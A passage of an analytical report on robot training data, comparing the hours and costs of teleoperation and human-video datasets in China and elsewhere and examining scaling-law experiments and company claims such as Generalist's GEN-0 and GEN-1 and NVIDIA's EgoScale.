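Clip counts make robot datasets look larger than they are. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, in the newsletter insidecm, converts clips to hours using AgiBot World, one of the few datasets whose makers report both. The dataset, from the Chinese humanoid maker AgiBot, has 1,001,552 recordings that total 2,976 hours, or 10.7 seconds each on average. At that length, a centre in Tianjin that projects 200 million clips a year would produce about 590,000 hours a year. Google DeepMind ran 13 robots for 17 months to collect about 130,000 recordings, which would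 come to roughly 390 hours.

NVIDIA's fastest-growing training data is human video. Its EgoScale project used about 21,000 hours of human video and only about four hours of robot data, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). NVIDIA's developer page for GR00T 1.7 lists a mixture of human video, real demonstrations and simulation, and VentureBeat's *Nvidia releases DreamDojo* describes a larger video set for models that predict what a robot's actions will do. For GR00T 2, 易 gives about 403,000 hours of first-person video. The 100,000 hours that Docca reported are the part NVIDIA has released publicly. The investment firm Activant Capital credits Generalist AI's GEN-0 with one of the largest collections of real-world manipulation data.

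The largest plans are Chinese. The retailer JD.com announced in April 2026 that it would gather 10 million hours of recordings of people at work within two years (易, 2026, *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*). It wants 100,000 employees and 500,000 outsiders to take part, and if all of them did, each would need to supply only about 17 usable hours. Scroll.in describes a neighbourhood where residents earn money by filming their chores. RoboScience, a start-up that extracts the paths of objects from internet video, said it would pass 10 million hours of video in 2026 (刘晓洁, 2026, *机器人为什么还不够聪明？*).

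Public money has gone mostly into centres where people teleoperate robots. *百亿砸训练场，机器人却更笨* (RFID世界网, 2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, counted more than 70 of these centres open by the end of June 2026 and 46 more planned or under construction. One in Beijing covers 10,000 square metres and has full-size copies of 16 workplace and home settings (Beijing Municipal Government, *Over 10,000 Square Meters*, 2025). The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center runs another with more than 150 robots. It had delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside customers by September 2026 and aims to reach a million (Yicai Global, *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, 2026).

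| Collection | Kind of data | Hours in hand | Hours planned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JD.com | people filmed at work and at home | no total published | 10 million by about April 2028 | 易 |
| RoboScience | internet video | over 1 million | over 10 million in 2026 | 刘晓洁 |
| Maniformer (AgiBot subsidiary) | people with wearable devices, no robot | over 1 million | – | Yicai Global |
| GR00T 2 (NVIDIA) | egocentric video | about 403,000 | – | 易 |
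| GR00T 2 (NVIDIA) | teleoperation | about 23,500 | – | 易 |
| GR00T 2 (NVIDIA) | handheld grippers | about 10,000 | – | 易 |
| GEN-0 (Generalist AI) | real-world manipulation | over 270,000 | – | Activant Capital |
| DreamDojo (NVIDIA) | egocentric video | 44,000 | – | VentureBeat |
| GR00T 1.7 (NVIDIA) | real demonstrations and human video | about 32,000, plus 8,000 simulated | – | NVIDIA |
| Beijing Humanoid centre | mostly robots in a collection centre | nearly 30,000 delivered | 1 million | Yicai Global |
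| AgiBot World | teleoperation | 2,976 | – | insidecm |

Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, and some of the data overlap. Even so, there are many hours of human video and far fewer of robot data. Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* (2026) puts the usable stock of real-robot data worldwide at a few hundred thousand hours. 刘晓洁 reports that no leading company holds more than about 300,000 hours, and that the industry expects the total to reach about a million during 2026. The claim that the data exist is stronger if human video, such as footage from a camera worn by a seamstress, counts as robot data.

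### What an hour of data costs

Two cost figures for robot training data circulate in China. RFID世界网 puts a usable hour of teleoperation at about 275 yuan at large scale and over 1,000 in small trials. It attributes the lower figure to brokers' research among suppliers, but doesn't name the brokers or list what the figure covers. For egocentric video, EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) gives about 100 yuan to capture an hour and another 500 to 700 to prepare it for training. Those numbers come from one unnamed industry expert who spoke to ChinaTalk. At face value, an hour of video costs more than twice as much as an hour of large-scale teleoperation, which contradicts the usual argument that filming people is cheaper.

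insidecm's reconstruction of the teleoperation cost explains most of the conflict. AgiBot's centre has at least one operator for each robot. In June 2025 a reporter there watched a drinks-making station complete about 200 clips in a day, or 36 minutes of data. At 21 to 26 yuan per hour of the operator's shift, labour alone comes to between 265 and 416 yuan per usable hour. A robot that costs 308,100 yuan and lasts three years adds 473. That makes 740 to 890 yuan before rent, labelling and quality checks. The centre's total output over nine months implies a far lower average of 6.6 minutes per robot per day, which would raise the cost to between 3,990 and 4,800 yuan.

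The brokers' 275 yuan therefore roughly covers the operator at a good station but not the robot. With the robot included, a working day costs about 440 to 530 yuan, so a centre would need 1.6 to 1.9 usable hours a day from each robot to bring the cost down to 275 yuan per usable hour. That is about three times what the drinks station managed, but less than the three hours Fan considers practical. insidecm's higher range is also weak, because it depends on AgiBot having published nearly all the clips the centre had collected. The market price for teleoperation that 易 reports, 500 to 1,000 yuan, is probably closer to the real cost of a well-run centre than either the brokers' figure or insidecm's.

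The video figure is mostly the cost of processing. In 许 (2026), *具身智能的数据困境，不只在数量*, an industry insider says that building the pipeline to clean, check and select data sometimes costs three to five times as much as collecting it. With 100 yuan for capture, the total would be 400 to 600 yuan, not far below the ChinaTalk expert's 600 to 800. Yet 易 found that data collected without a robot sells for only 100 to 300 yuan an hour. The most likely explanation is that this cheaper data has had little processing and the buyer has to do the rest. ChinaTalk's expert was talking about footage ready for training. ChinaTalk also reported that some buyers specify the lighting, background and movements, and may demand exclusive rights, which stops the vendor from spreading the cost over several customers.

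At market prices, video costs about a third to a fifth as much as teleoperation data. Most of that price advantage disappears when a vendor prepares the video fully for training, and the video still lacks the forces and motor commands that a robot records as it works. The cost of processing video has more room to fall, because much of the processing is software, while teleoperation needs one person per robot, in real time, however large the centre. RoboScience says that its automatic pipeline already turns video into training data for a few hundredths of a yuan per clip.

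The table prices 10 million hours, JD.com's target, at about 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Route | Yuan per hour | Total, billion yuan | Total, billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, brokers' figure | 275 | 2.75 | 0.4 |
| Teleoperation, market price | 500–1,000 | 5–10 | 0.7–1.4 |
| Teleoperation, rebuilt cost at a good station | 740–890 | 7.4–8.9 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Teleoperation, rebuilt cost at average output | 3,990–4,800 | 40–48 | 5.7–6.9 |
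| Video, capture only | 100 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Data without a robot, market price | 100–300 | 1–3 | 0.14–0.4 |
| Video, capture and processing | 600–800 | 6–8 | 0.9–1.1 |

A large company could afford these sums, except the one based on the centre's average output. 刘晓洁 reports that Chinese robotics and embodied-AI firms disclosed more than 46 billion yuan of new funding in the first half of 2026. The supply of robots is a tighter constraint than money. If each robot produces 36 usable minutes a day, 10 million hours of teleoperation would occupy about 46,000 robots for a year, more than the 40,000 or so humanoids that Chinese makers shipped in that half-year. Compute costs very little by comparison. The $140,000 estimated above for GR00T N1.5's robot training would buy about 3,600 hours of teleoperation, even at 275 yuan an hour.

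### The 100,000-year data gap

In his *Science Robotics* editorial, Goldberg compared one year of robot data with 100,000 years of reading and viewing, an estimate based on a 2024 post on X by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. Without breaks, 100,000 years is 876 million hours. At 10,000 tokens an hour, about the speed of speech, that would be roughly 9 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a large model. Many operators and robots together collected the year of robot data in under a year. Goldberg writes that at that pace, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

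He doesn't expect the two obvious shortcuts, simulation and online video, to help soon. Simulators get friction and small deformations wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he thinks nobody will be able to recover exact finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future. He wants to combine learned models with conventional engineering, which is built in separate modules that engineers can test and replace one at a time. His examples are Waymo's robot taxis and his own company's parcel sorters. He agrees that models trained end to end will eventually win, and questions only how soon. According to The Robot Report, a companion article in the same journal describes how divided roboticists are between the two approaches.

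The literal waiting time is already out of date. A million hours of real-robot data would be 114 years of data, not one. If the industry added that much every year, it would need almost 900 years to reach Goldberg's total. JD.com's plan for 5 million hours a year would take about 175 years, but only if video counts, and Goldberg says robot data must include motion commands.

The size of the target is more questionable, because it depends on which language model is used for comparison. GPT-3, the model in most of the hopeful comparisons, trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to Potter (2026) in *How to Train Your Robot*. By the same conversion, that is 30 million hours, or 3,400 years. Only three projects of JD.com's size would match it, again counting video.

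There is also no good reason to think that an hour of reading teaches a language model as much as an hour of handling objects teaches a robot. Yao Maoqing, who heads the data company Maniformer, argues in Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026) that the physical world is noisier and more repetitive than text, so robots need more hours. The opposing argument is that a VLA starts from a model that has already learned to see and read, so it has less to learn from robot data. Neither argument includes a measurement of how many hours of robot data equal an hour of reading.

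Estimates of how much data robots need vary widely. In Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026), the technology firm Qiangnao puts the threshold for training a general robot model at 10 million hours. Yao says that 100 million hours would let robots succeed at common tasks 70% to 80% of the time. According to 方 (2026), in *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈*, Tan Ping, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told a conference in November 2026 that practical robots might need a billion hours. Tan based his estimate on how efficiently language models learn, so it does not independently confirm Goldberg's similar figure of 876 million.

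Estimates of the gap vary even more. Qiangnao's threshold is 20 times its own count of 500,000 good hours worldwide. Yao compares the stock with 100 trillion tokens of text, which he converts to 10 billion hours of speech, and gets a gap of 20,000 times. RoboScience claims a gap of 1 million to 100 million times. Yao and RoboScience both sell or depend on large-scale data, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. Judging by these estimates, today's robot data probably falls short of what a general-purpose robot needs, but it is unclear whether the factor is 20 or many thousands.

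### Repeated and unusable recordings

Hour counts also overstate how much data there is to train on if many of the hours are useless. RFID世界网 reports that most Chinese centres record the same few tasks, such as grasping, carrying and opening cupboards, while data from cluttered homes, building sites and shops remain scarce. It also says that many projects aim only to collect as many clips as possible and that little of the data is usable, though it gives no percentage. According to insidecm, operators at a training ground in Shandong repeat one sequence more than a thousand times in a single setting. Liu Lige, who runs warehouse robots at JD Logistics, told Gasgoo that laboratory parcels come in standard shapes, while real warehouses have reflective packaging, floppy bags and tangled tape.

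Recordings from different robots are often incompatible. Liu Dong, chief executive of the start-up XYZ Embodied AI, told Gasgoo that his company once mixed more than 200,000 recordings from over 20 brands of robot and the result was unusable. Training worked only after the company built a platform that converted every camera view and joint reading to one format. Even robots of the same model can differ between production batches. His case suggests that some data that seems unusable only needs processing, and that the cost of processing should be counted in the cost of the data.

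Rejected footage is easier to measure. 易 tried Maniformer's filming platform in October 2026, wiped tables for half an hour and had just over 20 minutes accepted, earning less than 10 yuan. Customers can later refuse footage that the platform accepted, so the hours filmed, the hours approved and the hours customers keep are three different totals, and companies rarely say which one they are quoting. Similarly, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful for training, partly because steering a robot is clumsy.

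Some of the loudest complaints come from interested parties. PrismaX, which sells robot data, dismisses many new competitors as "egoslop" firms in *A Year of Robotics in 10 Minutes*. Robot makers who told Yicai Global that vendors' quality was uneven often run their own collection centres. Buyers are still paying, though. The annualised revenue of Maxinsights, which sells egocentric video, rose from $1 million to $250 million in a year, according to 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights*.

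If a third of all footage were useless, as in 易's half-hour, JD.com's 10 million hours would shrink to under 7 million, a small change when estimates of the need differ a hundredfold. Repetition could matter far more. An operator who repeats one ten-second sequence a thousand times adds about three hours to a dataset, but perhaps only one new situation. Li Zhongyu, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that playing the same clip 100,000 times adds almost no useful information, even if it adds up to 100,000 hours. A count of distinct objects, places and tasks is more informative than a count of hours. EgoScale's video covers 43,237 objects and 6,015 tasks in 9,869 scenes, according to NVIDIA's researchers, as EconoTimes reports.

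## Experiments that vary the training data

Researchers can measure what extra data is worth by training the same policy several times, on different amounts or kinds of recordings, and testing every version on the same tasks. They usually summarise the results with a power law:

remaining error = b × X^(−a)

Here X is the amount of data, counted in demonstrations, objects or some other unit. The remaining error is the distance from a perfect result, so a policy that scores 0.6 out of 1 has an error of 0.4. The constant b sets the height of the curve, and the exponent a sets how fast it falls. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by 10^(−a), and halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as much data. That is twice as much if a is 1, four times if a is 0.5, 32 times if a is 0.2 and about 1,000 times if a is 0.1. When the exponent is small, a slight error in measuring it greatly changes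 the estimate of how much data is needed.

### Ten times more pretraining data

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at AgiBot, pretrained versions of a policy called GO-1 on parts of AgiBot World, a dataset recorded entirely on one type of robot. They fine-tuned each version on four tasks (wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich) and tested it in 120 attempts, split between familiar settings, new objects and surroundings, and visual distractions. Each action within a task earned 1, 0.5 or 0 points.

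| Pretraining demonstrations | Average score | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 250,000 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 1 million | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Increasing the number of demonstrations from 100,000 to a million cut the error by about a fifth, to 0.79 of its earlier value. Since 10^(−0.1) is about 0.79, the exponent a is about 0.1. At that rate, halving the remaining error would take roughly 1,000 times more data, or a billion demonstrations.

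A million of these recordings last about 3,000 hours, so a billion would last about 3 million, less than a third of what JD.com plans to collect, though JD.com is filming people. On the same curve, a billion recordings would give a score of 0.79, and reaching 0.9 would take about 5 billion hours.

Shi and colleagues fitted their own curve, 1.24 × X^(−0.08), to all four results. On that curve, halving the error takes about 5,800 times more data instead of 1,000. The difference comes mostly from the version without pretraining. A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so they plotted that version at the amount of data used for fine-tuning, which treats a demonstration of the test task as equal to a pretraining demonstration of something else. The fit has a correlation of −0.99, but four points on a smooth trend will often produce a correlation that strong.

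Extrapolating either curve is risky. The curve 0.37 + 0.16 × (X/100,000)^(−0.5) also passes through the last three results, and it implies that the score never rises above 0.63, however much data a developer adds. A formula with three adjustable numbers can match almost any three points, so this fit isn't evidence of a ceiling, but the results don't rule one out either. Even at 10 million demonstrations, the curves with and without a ceiling would differ by only about 0.05.

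Compute grew along with the data. The smallest run used 32 chips for 100,000 training steps and the largest used 96 chips for 500,000, which is about 15 times more compute for ten times more data. The exponent therefore reflects the combined effect of data and compute, so the experiment cannot distinguish the bottleneck model from the substitutable one.

The choice of recordings mattered as much as their number. The researchers built three pretraining sets, each a tenth of the full dataset. Pretraining on recordings from a random tenth of the settings led to a score of 0.33, barely better than no pretraining. Pretraining on the tasks most relevant to the test led to 0.36. Using a tenth of the recordings from every task led to 0.46, even though fewer of them involved the skills under test. The gap between the worst and best tenth was about as large as the gain from using the whole dataset.

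Shi and colleagues also improved the score without adding recordings. People steer robots at different speeds, so two recordings of the same motion can pair the same picture with different movements. The researchers trained a small network to predict the usual speed at each moment and retimed the recordings to match. The score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as it had risen with 2.5 times more pretraining data.

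Demonstrations of the test task reduced error far more than pretraining demonstrations did. When the researchers varied only the fine-tuning data for the original GO-1, the exponents were 0.67 for wiping the table and 0.36 for making the sandwich. Halving the error would take about three times as many demonstrations for wiping the table and seven times as many for making the sandwich, compared with 1,000 times as many pretraining demonstrations.

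All of these exponents come from one way of training a robot. *Teach and Grow* describes a very different one, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turns a few demonstrations into reusable skills and calls other robot tools to carry them out, with no training on the new task. It averaged 99.9% success on LIBERO, a standard set of tasks, and 92.4% when the testers varied the conditions. The tasks are simulated, and an agent that stops to reason is slower than an ordinary policy, but the result shows how far a change of method can move a robot's performance from what an existing scaling curve predicts.

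### New places and repeated demonstrations

The best evidence on variety comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with a handheld gripper and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. They focused on two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, they used 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 places with a different object in each. They recorded about 120 demonstrations for every object or place.

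They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these objects or places, using varying shares of the demonstrations, and tested them only on objects or places absent from training. Each policy had 40 attempts when only the object or only the place was new, and 80 when both were. A random draw decided which policy ran next, and the testers scored each step of the task from 0 to 3.

The error fell roughly as a power law in the number of objects, places or object-place pairs. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) gives exponents from 0.45 to 0.84, so halving the error required 2.3 to 4.7 times as many objects or places.

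More demonstrations of the same place and object stopped raising scores at 50 per pair, whether the training data covered 8, 16 or 32 pairs. In another test, with 16 places and four objects in each, scores stopped improving at about 800 of the 6,400 demonstrations. Adding objects per place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference with 16.

Lin and colleagues checked their recipe of 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both in one afternoon. In eight unfamiliar places, the policies succeeded 87.5% and 90% of the time. If every simple task took this little time, the same four people could collect data for 1,000 tasks in 500 afternoons. But they trained a separate policy for each task and tested only new objects of a familiar kind, so their results don't show how well one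 policy would learn 1,000 tasks or perform a task it was never taught.

Their curves have the same weakness as those of Shi and colleagues. Each rests on six points and assumes that the error can fall to zero. The researchers knew that some error might be impossible to remove, but thought six points were too few to estimate how much. They predicted that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs, about 37 times as many as they had, and left the prediction for others to test. The results also depended on a vision network pretrained on a large collection of images. Without pretraining, the water-pouring policy scored 0.03 instead of 0.90.

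Lin's exponents differ greatly from Shi's because Lin and colleagues counted new places and objects for the same task, while Shi and colleagues counted recordings of mostly different tasks. An hour of data can follow either scaling curve, depending on what it contains.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPocket*, found a similar trend on the mouse task with 1,600 demonstrations from 64 pairs. They also collected data where the policy was weakest. A phone attached to a handheld gripper showed the policy's next movement, and the user recorded a correction when it looked wrong. On four other tasks, this was up to twice as data-efficient as collecting more ordinary demonstrations. But when an expert watched videos of towel-folding failures and recorded corrections without the phone display, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

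More data can also make a policy worse. In *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that picks out the most varied subset of a dataset. On three of four real tasks, a policy trained on the subset did better than one trained on everything. They tested 20 saved versions of each policy, 50 times per version, and reported the best one. If all 20 versions truly succeeded half the time, luck alone would lift the best result to about 63%. Both policies were selected this way, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the success rates.

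*What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation* (Saxena et al., 2025) found that variety in camera positions and in the arrangement of objects was especially important. Training on recordings selected from an existing dataset to suit a new task beat earlier training methods by up to 70%.

### Tighter tolerances

Varied training data helps a robot cope with a new kitchen, but in a factory, fitting a part into a narrow hole may matter more. Xu and colleagues derived their law, in which the data needed rises steeply as the tolerance approaches a limit, from more than 100 training runs in simulation. They also fitted an ordinary power law at each tolerance, for inserting a peg and for stacking slender blocks. The tolerance is the peg's clearance in the hole for the first task and half the width of the base for the second.

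| Tolerance | Peg: exponent a | Peg: data to halve failures | Blocks: exponent a | Blocks: data to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times | 0.26 | 14 times |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times | 0.16 | 76 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times | 0.12 | 320 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times | 0.11 | 550 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times | 0.06 | 100,000 times |

Every exponent in the table was measured with the same robot arm, simulator and learning method. An exponent measured on an easy version of a task is therefore a poor guide to the hard version, even when the two differ by only a few millimetres. The largest factors are rough because each point behind the fits came from a single training run, and a small error in an exponent close to zero changes the factor a lot.

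Better demonstrations made policies more precise at inserting the peg. The usual demonstrator was a cautious program that paused at the hole to make two small corrections, and it succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres of clearance. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a program that pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, and they kept its successful attempts. Policies trained on those had a precision limit of 1.27 millimetres instead of 2.35. The cautious program's corrections had paired very similar pictures with different movements, much as the varying speeds of human operators did in Shi's experiment. Failed attempts are almost free in a simulator, but at that success rate a company using teleoperation would pay for about two attempts to get each usable recording.

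In a third task, rolling a ball to a target, adding demonstrations did not predictably improve performance until the researchers made the network larger. The power law then fitted almost perfectly. This is a small but clear example of the bottleneck model, with network size as the scarce input.

### Pretrained and single-task policies

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute tested how much work earlier training saves when a robot learns a new task. The team pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, covering more than 500 of its own tasks as well as public data, and fine-tuned it on one task at a time. For comparison, it also trained a new policy from scratch on each task's demonstrations alone.

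TRI's *Pretrained large behavior models accelerate robot learning* reports 1,800 attempts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The team ran 50 real attempts for each combination of task, policy and test condition, and usually 200 for each in simulation. The people running the real robots did not know which policy was in control, and the order was random. Before each attempt they matched the objects on the table to a reference picture laid over the camera view. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the real attempts and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them.

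On five long real tasks absent from pretraining, including slicing an apple and installing a bicycle rotor, the pretrained policy clearly beat one trained from scratch on success rate in two and on steps completed in four. In simulation, it needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match the policy trained from scratch. On the real task of setting a breakfast table, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the policy trained from scratch did with all of them, but the latter was easy to beat because it never set the table successfully.

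Pretraining helped most when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policy was clearly better on three under normal conditions and on ten after the team altered the scenes. The policy could also fail in odd ways. When the task was to turn a cup upside down, the robot didn't move in 89 of 200 attempts.

The team then varied the pretraining data, using a quarter of its own tasks, half of them, all of them, and all of them plus public data. It tested each version on five difficult simulated tasks. With only 15% of the demonstrations available for fine-tuning, each larger pretraining set measurably improved the share of steps completed. A developer with plenty of demonstrations of the new task may need less pretraining. Because the team made the smaller sets by removing whole tasks, the amount and variety of data shrank together.

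These results are good evidence that pretraining makes each new task easier to learn. They are weaker evidence that it makes robots reliable, because success rates on the difficult simulated tasks were too low to show differences between the pretraining sets. After testing, the team also discovered a mistake in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which might have hurt the pretrained policy's performance.

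### A meta-analysis of 327 papers

Sartor and Thompson tried to find the typical exponent across the field. They searched 327 papers on large robot models and on language models used in robotics, and found that 13% both varied data, model size or compute and reported success rates. They fitted a separate curve to each experiment with at least three data points, including a constant for error that extra resources cannot remove. They then analysed the 87% of curves with exponents between 0 and 1.

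| What varied | Curves | Mean a | Median a | Increase needed to halve removable error, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, all | 131 | 0.276 | 0.217 | 24 times |
| Data, familiar tasks | 15 | 0.389 | 0.377 | 6 times |
| Data, unfamiliar tasks | 27 | 0.155 | 0.113 | 460 times |
| Model size | 34 | 0.246 | 0.172 | 56 times |
| Compute | 24 | 0.141 | 0.105 | 740 times |

The median for unfamiliar tasks is close to the 0.1 from Shi's experiment, which also tested tasks outside the pretraining data, so Shi's result looks fairly ordinary. This is also a reason for caution about expecting general-purpose robots soon, because such robots have to handle new tasks.

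Sartor and Thompson conclude from the averages that robots improve faster with scale than language models do, comparing their data exponent of 0.276 with one of 0.076 for language. But their exponent describes how often robots fail at tasks, while the language exponent describes error in predicting text. Lin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that prediction error is an unreliable guide to a robot's success, so the two exponents aren't directly comparable.

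The pooled average exponent mixes simulated and real robots, and tasks of very different difficulty. Pearce et al. (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-Training Agents and World Models*, found that the numbers in scaling laws depend heavily on the task, the model's design and how it divides its input into units. In the table from Xu and colleagues, the exponent varies almost fourfold within a single task. An average of 131 exponents therefore describes the mix of published experiments rather than any particular robot. All 24 compute curves came from one paper.

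The individual fits are also fragile. An experiment with only three points cannot test a curve with three adjustable numbers, and the median data experiment covered only a tenfold range in the amount of data. Sartor and Thompson acknowledge the shortage of points and say they did not set out to predict how any particular robot would perform.

Small numbers of attempts make this worse. Suppose a policy's true failure rate falls from 50% to 40% when its training data grows tenfold, so the exponent a is about 0.1. The table shows the range in which the measured exponent would lie about two-thirds of the time if researchers tested only the policies trained on the smallest and largest datasets.

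| Attempts per policy | Measured exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 to 0.19 | 36 times, up to no finite amount |
| 200 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 120 to 1.7 million times |
| 1,000 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 350 to 10,000 times |

Shi's result is about as precise as the middle row. The score at 100,000 demonstrations had a standard error of 0.04, and if the score at a million was equally uncertain, the exponent is 0.10 ± 0.05.

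Noise of this size also biases an average that excludes negative exponents. With 50 attempts per policy, about one experiment in six would suggest that more data made the robot worse, even though it helped. Dropping those experiments would raise the average exponent from 0.10 to about 0.125. Dropping exponents above 1 lowers the average, and Sartor and Thompson don't estimate the net effect. Testing a wider range of dataset sizes would help as much as running more attempts, because the same measurement error affects the exponent half as much over a hundredfold range as over a tenfold one. TRI ran 1,000 simulated attempts for each point in its comparison of pretraining sets, but it reported which sets did better without giving an exponent.

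## Large pretraining runs by companies

The million demonstrations in AgiBot World, the largest pretraining set in the experiments above, total about 3,000 hours. Companies have since trained on between 20,000 and 500,000 hours, and they present the results as evidence that robot learning now scales as language modelling did. The most cited runs are GEN-0 and GEN-1 from the start-up Generalist AI, EgoScale from NVIDIA, and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 from the Chinese electronics maker Xiaomi. All of these models trained first on recordings of people working with their hands, then on robot data.

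The companies report validation loss and success rates side by side. The loss curves are smooth, but the success rates usually come from a few dozen attempts at a handful of tasks.

### GEN-0 and the size threshold

Generalist introduced GEN-0 in the November 2025 blog post *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. The company had pretrained the model on 270,000 hours of manipulation recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, the collection would take about 27 weeks to build. The training system could process 6.85 years of recordings a day, so one pass over the collection would take about four and a half days. This fits Epoch AI's view that chips are not the scarce input.

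Generalist explained in April 2026 that the 270,000 hours of pretraining data contained no robot data, although one section of the post has the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". People recorded the data with low-cost wearable devices while they worked. The company used robot data later, when it adapted the model to each task.

In the best-known result, Generalist trained models with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted the next movement in a long task that it had kept out of pretraining. The smallest model stopped improving early, the 6-billion-parameter model did better, and the 7-billion-parameter model did best. Generalist calls the early stop "ossification", meaning that a small model given too much data stops learning from more of it, and describes the change with model size as a phase transition. Language researchers had seen ossification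 in models of around 10 million parameters. Generalist infers that physical skill needs a much larger model than language does before extra data helps.

Three model sizes are too few to locate a threshold, though some accounts put one at 7 billion parameters. If there is a sharp change, it could lie anywhere between 1 and 6 billion, and where it lies probably also depends on the amount of data. In the simulated kitchen experiments described earlier, with a few thousand demonstrations per task, models larger than 219 million parameters did not consistently perform better. Under the bottleneck model, a larger dataset would need a larger model to absorb it.

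Generalist also fitted a power law to the prediction error after fine-tuning and used it to predict the error on handling clothes after a billion recordings. The company didn't give the exponent in the text, so a reader can't work out how much data would halve the error. Like the curves that Lin and colleagues fitted, the law assumes that the error can fall to zero.

Generalist tested its models on robots in blind comparisons, in which the testers did not know which model was in control. After fine-tuning on 5.6 hours of task data, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. The highest success rates, up to 99% in certain cases, appeared only when Generalist combined all its pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data, about a hundred times the 5.6 hours used earlier. Pretraining had not yet removed the need for a large amount of task-specific data.

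### GEN-1's 99%

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of the same kind of data. Generalist reports that the model needed only about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

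Generalist's advertised averages match the mean results on these three tasks, which the company chose. The post doesn't give the number of attempts behind each percentage.

The jump from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining, because only the pretraining changed. The jump from 64% to 99% is much weaker evidence for scale. The dataset grew less than twofold, while failures fell from 36% to 1%. The largest exponent Lin and colleagues found for new objects and places was 0.84, and even with that exponent the extra data would have cut failures only to about 21%.

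Generalist also lists more compute, a better pretraining method, practice by trial and error, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. It describes GEN-1 as a system rather than a model, and it doesn't report how much each change contributed. Most of the gain probably came from better algorithms. That fits Levine's account, in which designs are still changing and reinforcement learning provides the last few points of reliability. It also means nobody can treat the improvement as part of a scaling curve and extrapolate from it.

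GEN-1 also folded a box faster, taking 12.1 seconds from the first touch to the last fold, compared with about 34 for GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0. It packed a phone in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. Because the robot practised, it could work faster than the people who had demonstrated the task.

Generalist also published long runs without human intervention, covering 86 T-shirts, more than 200 vacuums, 200 boxes, 100 phones and 1,800 blocks. T-shirt folding isn't one of the three tasks in the 99% average, so the 86 shirts come from a separate test. An unbroken run gives only a lower limit on reliability.

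The newsletter This Week in Robotic Learning found only one like-for-like comparison with another company, the box folding. It described the folding of varied laundry in an unfamiliar home by Physical Intelligence's π0.6 as probably more impressive than folding 86 shirts in a row. Generalist admits that some of the tasks it attempted did not reach 99%, and the newsletter asks whether the company reached that level on nearly all of its simple tasks, half of them or a fifth. The answer matters to a customer deciding whether GEN-1 will work on a new task.

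### EgoScale's three stages

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages of training, two of which used robots, although NVIDIA's main claim is that 20,854 hours of first-person video taught robots dexterous skills.

| Stage | Human data | Robot data | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20,854 hours of video | none | 100,000 |
| Paired training | about 50 hours | about 4 hours | 50,000 |
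| Fine-tuning on one task | none in the main tests | 20 or 100 teleoperated demonstrations | 10,000 |

In pretraining, software estimated the positions of the camera and 21 points on each hand, then converted these into movements of a robot hand with 22 moving joints. For the paired stage, people and robots did the same 344 kinds of tabletop task, with matching cameras and the same motion-tracking gloves. This taught the model which robot movement corresponds to which human one. People then demonstrated the final task by teleoperating the robot.

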